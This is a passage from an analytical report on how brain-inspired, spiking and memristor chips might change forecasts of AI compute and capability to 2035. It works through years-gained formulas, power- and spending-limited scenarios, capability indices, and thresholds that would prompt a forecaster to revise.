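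Redwood runs on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon* (Peddie, 2026) calls the project "a prototype and a projection". Engineers can use an FPGA to check that the logic works, but they would need a chip built to the design to measure the speed and energy efficiency it achieves. The company would still have to lay out the circuits, pay for production and test the result.

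The software part may matter more for brain-inspired chips, because poor software is the main obstacle for spiking chips. Rao argues in Dong-A Ilbo that AI can write the whole stack of code for a new machine, which would reduce the need to stay compatible with existing tools. He also credits AI tools with his company's quick progress to a test chip. He is a founder describing his own company, but his chip is unconventional, whereas Redwood is an accelerator for ordinary AI models.

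AI tools can do less to speed up the stages that depend on physical tests and on buyers. Engineers still have to measure how a memristor drifts over months, and a factory needs many production runs before it can make a new material reliably. A data-centre operator will want to see a chip work for some time before ordering 100,000 of them.

Suppose, for illustration, that a new memristor chip needs three years for a reliable device, two for a factory process, one and a half each for the chip and its software, and one each for models and large orders, or ten years in total. If AI tools cut the chip and software stages to almost nothing, the wait would fall to about seven years. If supercomputers keep improving by a factor of 1.34 a year, a 30-fold advantage would shrink to 3.9-fold after seven years and 1.6-fold after ten.

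However, NVIDIA and its rivals can use the same tools. If AI-assisted design raised the yearly improvement in conventional chips from 1.34x to 1.5x, the memristor chip's advantage after seven years would be 1.8x. The chip would arrive three years earlier, but with almost the same small advantage.

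## Putting a change of hardware into a forecast of AI capability

A new kind of chip enters a forecast as a jump in useful compute, which a forecaster can convert into years of ordinary growth. If compute grows by a factor of g each year, it grows by gᵗ in t years. A one-off gain of G is worth the number of years it takes gᵗ to reach G:

years gained = log G ÷ log g

| One-off gain | Years gained at 1.67× a year | At 2× | At 2.5× | At 5× |
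|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 10× | 4.5 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| 100× | 9.0 | 6.6 | 5.0 | 2.9 |

The world's AI fleet would grow roughly 1.67 times a year on the power and efficiency trends described earlier, while the rate for the leading supercomputers is 2.5 times a year. The compute used for the largest training runs grew faster, by 4.2 times a year from 2018 to 2024. The same 100-fold gain is worth about three times as many years of growth at the slowest of these rates as at the fastest.

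### One jump or faster growth

The formula assumes that growth returns to its old rate after the jump. A technology that raised the growth rate instead would matter less at first and more later. Suppose GPUs become 1.34 times as efficient each year, while a new kind of chip starts at the same efficiency and becomes 1.5 times as efficient each year. After ten years, the new chip would be 3.1 times as efficient as GPUs. A different chip that started with a tenfold lead and then improved only as fast as GPUs would stay ahead of the new chip for about 20 years. In a forecast to 2035, the size of the jump therefore matters more than the growth rate, unless the difference in growth rates is very large.

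Estimating a growth rate requires testing several generations of one hardware family on the same task, so a single prototype is not enough. Intel's two large spiking machines come closest to such a series, and their efficiency improved more slowly than that of GPU systems. A forecaster should model brain-inspired hardware as a one-time jump until better evidence appears.

### The share of work that can move

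Few chips suit every kind of AI work. Suppose a data centre uses 100 megawatts, half for training and half for inference, and a new chip does the inference with a hundredth of the energy. Inference then needs 0.5 megawatts, which frees 49.5 megawatts. If the operator expands training and inference in proportion, both grow to only 1.98 times their original level, because each unit of training still takes as much energy as before.

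In general, if a share s of the work moves to chips that are G times as efficient:

total gain = 1 ÷ ((1 − s) + s ÷ G)

If a share s of the work moves to the new hardware, output can grow by a factor of at most 1 ÷ (1 − s), however large the saving G on that work. This limit is 2 when half the work moves. With 90 per cent of the work moved, a 100-fold saving would raise output 9.2-fold.

This limit applies only if training and inference have to grow together. An operator that kept training constant could use its 50 megawatts of inference power to run the new chips and do 100 times as much inference. Whether that counts as a 100-fold gain depends on how useful the extra inference is.

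### Three scenarios to 2035

The scenarios below start from one unit of useful compute in 2026 and run for nine years. In the first, conventional chips do all the work. In the second, new chips take over part of inference. In the third, they take over part of both training and inference.

The scenarios use a spending forecast by S&P Global (2026). It predicts that yearly revenue from AI infrastructure for inference will rise from $101 billion in 2025 to $532 billion in 2030, while revenue from infrastructure for training and fine-tuning will rise from $127 billion to $336 billion. The total grows by a factor of 1.31 a year, and inference's share rises from 44 to 61 per cent.

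| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Power available for AI | 1.25× a year | International Energy Agency forecast to 2030, extended to 2035 |
| Spending on AI compute | 1.31× a year | S&P Global forecast to 2030, extended to 2035 |
| GPU work per joule | 1.34× a year | Trend in leading supercomputers |
| GPU work per dollar | 1.3× a year | Trend in leading supercomputers |
| Inference as a share of all work | 60% | S&P Global forecast for 2030 |
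| New chips' energy advantage over 2035 GPUs | 10× | Assumption |
| Price of new chips at equal speed | Same as GPUs | Assumption |
| Electricity as a share of cost | 10% | The cost example given earlier |
| Suitable work moved by the end of 2035 | 50% | Assumption |

The formula above gives the gain when power is the limit. If spending is the limit instead, the new chips save only part of the electricity bill. Suppose a job on GPUs costs 0.9 for hardware and 0.1 for electricity. Chips with the same hardware cost that use a tenth of the electricity would lower the total from 1 to 0.91.

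| Scenario | Share of work on new chips | Compute in 2035, power as limit | Compute in 2035, spending as limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0% | 104× | 120× |
| Cheaper inference only | 30% | 142× | 124× |
| Training and inference moved | 50% | 189× | 126× |

If power is the limit, moving only inference to brain-inspired chips adds the equivalent of about seven months of compute growth, and moving both training and inference adds 14 months. If spending is the limit, the same changes add three weeks and about a month, respectively.

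In practice, power and money limit growth at the same time, and the lower limit applies. If the two are equally tight in 2026, power later becomes the tighter limit, and the no-change scenario ends at 104. New chips relax the power limit, so growth continues until money runs short, at 124 if only inference moves to the new chips and at 126 if training moves too. In either case the gain is about 20 per cent, or four to five months of growth.

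These inputs already favour the new chips. Chips ten times as efficient as the GPUs of 2035 would be about 140 times as efficient as today's. And if large orders begin only at the end of 2033, buyers would have to choose the new chips for 60–80% of the capacity they add in 2034 and 2035 to move half of all work to them by then.

### Which input matters most

The next table takes the third scenario with power as the limit, where the result is 189, and changes one input at a time.

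| Input | Low value | High value | Compute in 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work on new chips | 10% | 90% | 114× to 546× |
| Yearly growth in power | 1.15× | 1.35× | 89× to 377× |
| Yearly gain in GPU efficiency | 1.28× | 1.40× | 125× to 280× |
| New chips' lead over 2035 GPUs | 3× | 100× | 156× to 206× |

The share of work has the largest effect, although its range covers nearly every possible value. If the share ranged only from 25 to 75 per cent, the growth of power would matter more. The chips' lead matters least, since raising it from tenfold to 100-fold adds 9 per cent to the total. Companies advertise this lead, but a forecaster learns more from finding out which models a chip can run.

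When spending is the limit, the chip's price matters far more than its energy use. Because the new chip saves only 9 per cent of the cost, a buyer with a limited budget would pay at most about 10 per cent more for it than for an equally fast GPU. If the chip cost half as much as the GPU, the spending-limited result in the third scenario would rise from 126 to 165.

The scenarios describe the world's total AI compute, but one developer's share of it can change faster. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. A company that raised its share from 12 to 24 per cent would double its compute with ordinary GPUs, more than the 1.8-fold gain from moving half of all work to new chips.

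### Two measures of capability

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one number. A model's score rises most when it does well on tests where other models do poorly. The size of a point is arbitrary, since Epoch AI set the scale by giving Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and OpenAI's GPT-5 150.

In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through many intermediate steps before they answer. Since then the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without such reasoning, according to data Epoch AI collected up to 1 September 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has the highest score in the data, at 162.5. The trend line reaches 170 at the start of 2027, and the 90 per cent interval for the next leading model at that date is 166 to 176. In another analysis,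 with data going back to 2021, Epoch AI found that growth rose from about 8 to about 15 points a year around April 2024.

The research organisation METR measures an AI model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do a software task that the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. According to 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, this horizon doubled every seven months before 2024 and has doubled every four months since.

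A forecaster can't use either measure to convert extra compute directly into a date for reaching a given ability, because both trends plot ability against time and so combine the effects of better chips, larger budgets, better software and longer reasoning. The ECI grew faster after 2024 without a matching change in the kind of chip developers used, so a forecaster who looked only at hardware would have missed the acceleration.

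There is also no agreed score at which an AI can do a given job. Time horizons are easier to interpret than ECI points, but they mainly cover software tasks, and a model that succeeds half the time still needs someone to check its work. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* adds that equal steps on any of these scales needn't be equal steps in ability. A rise from 150 to 160 on the ECI may be a larger or smaller improvement than one from 140 to 150.

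### Adding software to the years-gained formula

Better software lets developers reach the same capability with less training compute. Epoch AI estimates that the compute needed falls about sixfold each year. Forecasters multiply training compute by this improvement to get "effective compute". If software contributes a yearly factor of a, and progress in software doesn't depend on hardware:

years gained = log G ÷ (log g + log a)

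In the third scenario with power as the limit, the 1.8-fold gain was worth 14 months of hardware growth. If software also improves sixfold each year, the hardware gain is worth only about three months of progress in effective compute, assuming training receives its full share of the extra compute.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, make the opposite assumption, that software progress depends on compute. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which also need chips. In their model, A is the software multiplier and E is the compute used for experiments:

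dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The term with β makes ideas harder to find as software improves, and λ sets how much extra experiments help. Over time, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If compute grows half as fast, software and the time horizon eventually do too.

Under these assumptions, a jump in research compute also brings later gains in software, so the software term drops out of the denominator and the original formula holds. The third scenario's gain is again worth 14 months once software has caught up. It is worth three months if researchers' effort, rather than compute, limits progress in software, and the evidence doesn't settle which of the two is the limit.

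Whitfill and colleagues checked part of the model on two families of AI models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models within each family share the same algorithms but differ in training compute. They estimated most of the time horizons from benchmark scores. On logarithmic scales, the time horizon within each family rose roughly in a straight line with training compute. A single slope explained 91 per cent of the variation that remained after allowing for differences between families and benchmarks. The line flattened for the largest models, and they don't consider the result decisive. They also tested only the link between training compute and ability, not the assumption about software.

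### Better models, more copies and longer reasoning

More training compute can produce a more capable model. Cheaper inference lets users get more work out of an existing model, which can be very valuable even though it doesn't change what the model can do.

One use of cheap inference is to run more copies of a model. If a model solves a problem in 10 per cent of attempts, ten independent attempts will include at least one correct answer about 65 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The extra attempts help only if the model can sometimes solve the problem and someone can recognise the correct answer.

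The energy saved by a more efficient chip could also be used for longer reasoning, which can improve the answers users get. A model that generates ten times as many tokens before answering can check its steps and try other approaches. Each answer then takes at least ten times as much energy, so a tenfold saving would at most offset the increase. The answer also takes ten times as long unless the chip generates tokens faster, so an efficient but slow chip would suit overnight research better than live conversation.

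In the second scenario, operators could instead expand only inference, leaving training's power unchanged and giving half of inference's power to the new chips. They could then do 5.5 times as much inference for the same total power, whereas the formula for balanced growth gave a total gain of only 1.37-fold. The 5.5-fold figure is the relevant one for forecasting how much work AI does, but it may considerably overstate the effect on when a new ability first appears.

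Some training also includes inference. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many attempts at a problem, and training strengthens the patterns that led to good ones. Generating the attempts is inference, so inference chips could do that part of a training run. The developer would still need GPUs to update the weights, and would have to copy the new weights to the inference chips after each update. Frequent updates are easier on digital chips than on memristor arrays, and impossible on a chip with its weights built in.

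### How forecasters treat hardware

Earlier forecasts used the brain to estimate how much compute advanced AI would need, not as a design for chips. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated how much compute it would take to train the equivalent of a human brain and when developers could afford it. Her median date was 2050, according to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). Tom Davidson's 2023 model kept the brain-based requirement but let AI speed up research on both software and hardware. It originally gave 2040 as the date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. With newer data it gives the late 2020s or early 2030s, because compute and algorithms improved faster than Davidson expected.

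Both models could include brain-inspired chips without a new structure, because the chips would appear only as faster growth in compute or a lower price for it. A forecaster would have to supply the date the chips arrive, their lead over conventional chips and the share of AI work they would do.

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) examines feedback loops in which AI improves software, designs better chips or builds more of them. It estimates that chip technology could improve about 200-fold within the current paradigm and around a millionfold if it approached Landauer's limit, while software could raise effective compute by about 10¹². On these estimates, software has room for about twice as many tenfold improvements as chip technology, even if chips approach that physical limit.

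Those numbers, which come from what Forethought calls a rough research note, describe how far progress could go but not how fast. At 1.34 times a year, the millionfold gain would take 47 years, though AI-designed chips could shorten that.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, models software research in much more detail than hardware. Its main milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI good enough to replace a leading company's whole coding staff. Its 2026 update estimates when this will arrive from trends in time horizons, revenue, and how much AI speeds up programmers. In its model, ECI rises by a fixed number of points for each tenfold increase in training compute, and by further points each year as software improves.

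The model still leaves out AI's effect on hardware research. Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, considers this effect important after the Automated Coder arrives. He thinks that if the model included it, AI would be quite unlikely to take five years or more from that point to outperform top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. To adjust for the omission, he caps this period in each simulation at two, five or ten years, or leaves it uncapped, with equal probability for each of the four options. His adjustment covers faster chip design and production in general, so it is of little use for estimating the effect of brain-inspired chips in particular. It would also not change the forecast date of the Automated Coder.

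### Neuroscience as a source of growth

In *Exponential scaling of neural algorithms*, Aimone (2017) argues that brain-inspired computing could provide lasting growth after Moore's law. He thinks a one-off efficiency gain would interest mainly specialised users. The growth he proposes would come from knowledge of the brain, rather than from the better materials and smaller devices that drove Moore's law.

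Aimone describes a loop in which better computers help neuroscientists record more neurons, analyse the results and learn how the brain computes. Engineers then turn those findings into new algorithms and chips, which support the next round of research. The number of neurons recorded in a single experiment had already grown exponentially for decades, and the US BRAIN Initiative aimed to record a million at once in awake animals. Aimone expected new families of algorithms to follow deep learning, first networks that handle time better and later ones modelled on memory and decision-making.

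More data about the brain doesn't guarantee better computing. Aimone notes that deep learning drew mainly on neuroscience from the 1940s and 1950s, and that research on the hippocampus had very little influence on computing, even though it was about as thorough as research on the visual cortex. He acknowledges that nobody knows the "neural equivalent of a FLOP". He suggests measuring how much training data an algorithm needs, but doubts that this would work for every future kind of algorithm. Without a common measure, a forecaster has no growth rate to extrapolate.

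An algorithm learned from the brain might also run well on a GPU. It would then count as software progress and help conventional chips as much as new ones. Aimone's loop favours brain-inspired hardware only if the new algorithms do something GPUs handle badly, such as leaving most of a network inactive.

Others, including the philosopher Toby Ord, expect compute growth to slow before any such loop could take effect. Whitfill and colleagues estimate how much a slowdown could delay AI progress, using OpenAI's spending projections, under which its compute growth slows from about 2028. In their forecast, models complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033 instead of 2029. For 80 per cent reliability, the delay is seven years. Epoch AI's *AI 2030* is more optimistic and argues that investment, energy and hardware could support continued exponential growth until 2030.

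Slower growth would make a one-off gain more valuable. If compute grew only 1.25 times a year, a tenfold jump would equal ten years of growth, compared with 2.5 years at the current pace of the leading supercomputers. But a slowdown caused by falling investment would also leave less money for new hardware. Brain-inspired chips would matter most if investors stayed willing to pay while power ran short or GPUs stopped improving.

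### Signs that should change the forecast

The thresholds below come from the arithmetic and measured results above. Another forecaster could reasonably choose somewhat different numbers, but should do so before new results arrive.

| Sign | Threshold | Change to the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per token at equal quality, for the whole system, against a current GPU system serving many users | At least 3 times lower, on a model of 8 billion weights or more | Give the inference scenario substantial weight |
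| Training on brain-inspired hardware | A competitive language model of at least 10 billion weights, trained mostly on it | Start using the scenario in which training moves too |
| Orders | The output of 100,000 H100s in one year | Bring forward the date of wide use |
| Price | No more than 10% above an equally fast GPU | Count the gain even if money is the limit |
| Improvement between generations | Faster than 1.34× a year, twice in a row, on the same task | Model faster growth as well as a jump |
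| GPU efficiency | Growth below 1.2× a year for three years | Let the new chips' lead last longer |
| Electricity as a share of AI computing costs | Above one third | Give energy savings more weight in the spending scenarios |

The threshold is a threefold lead in energy efficiency because GPUs, which improve by a factor of 1.34 a year, would erase a smaller lead in under four years. No spiking or analogue chip is known to have met it. The best reported result for a language model on Loihi 2 comes from a comparison with only a small GPU. A chip with local memory and no spikes, such as AMD's Taalas design, could meet the threshold first. That would be a reason to move up the forecast date for local memory, but not the date for spikes.

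An order for a large number of a new kind of chip matters more to a forecast than an announcement, because it would be evidence that a buyer had tested the software, trusted the supply and found enough suitable work. Even an order that matched the output of 100,000 H100s would have little direct effect on total compute, since that output was between 1 and 2 per cent of the estimated world fleet in March 2025.

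Two of the signs concern conventional computing. If GPU efficiency grew by only 1.2 times a year, a tenfold lead over GPUs would last almost 13 years instead of eight. If electricity rose to a third of costs, a tenfold energy saving would cut total costs by 30 per cent instead of 9. Either change would strengthen the case for brain-inspired chips even if the chips did not improve.

### Why FLOP counts would mislead

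Forecasters often track AI progress by counting models above a threshold of training compute. The first model that Epoch AI estimates to have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. Extrapolating the trend gives about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. These counts are a workable measure of progress because nearly all developers train on similar hardware.

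The number of operations used to train a model on spiking hardware would not reliably indicate its capability. Suppose a developer trained a spiking model as capable as one that takes 10²⁶ FLOP on GPUs. If each synaptic operation replaced 10 FLOP, as in the handwritten-digit test, training would take 10²⁵ operations, and a tracker that treated them as FLOP would miss the model. If each replaced half a FLOP, the count would be 2 × 10²⁶. The developer could also raise the count by including every operation the chip skipped, as Intel did for Hala Point.

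Analogue hardware raises a different problem. For a memristor array, anyone tracking compute has to count the multiplications a digital chip would have done to do the same work, so a noisy result counts the same as an exact one. For coupled oscillators that settle into an answer, there may be no sequence of operations to count.

Estimates based on chip sales would fail too, because they use peak FLOP/s to convert each chip into an equivalent number of H100s. Analysts could avoid the conversion by recording energy and cost at equal quality, as recommended earlier. Developers rarely publish these figures, so spiking or analogue hardware could spread for some time before it showed up in the usual compute statistics.
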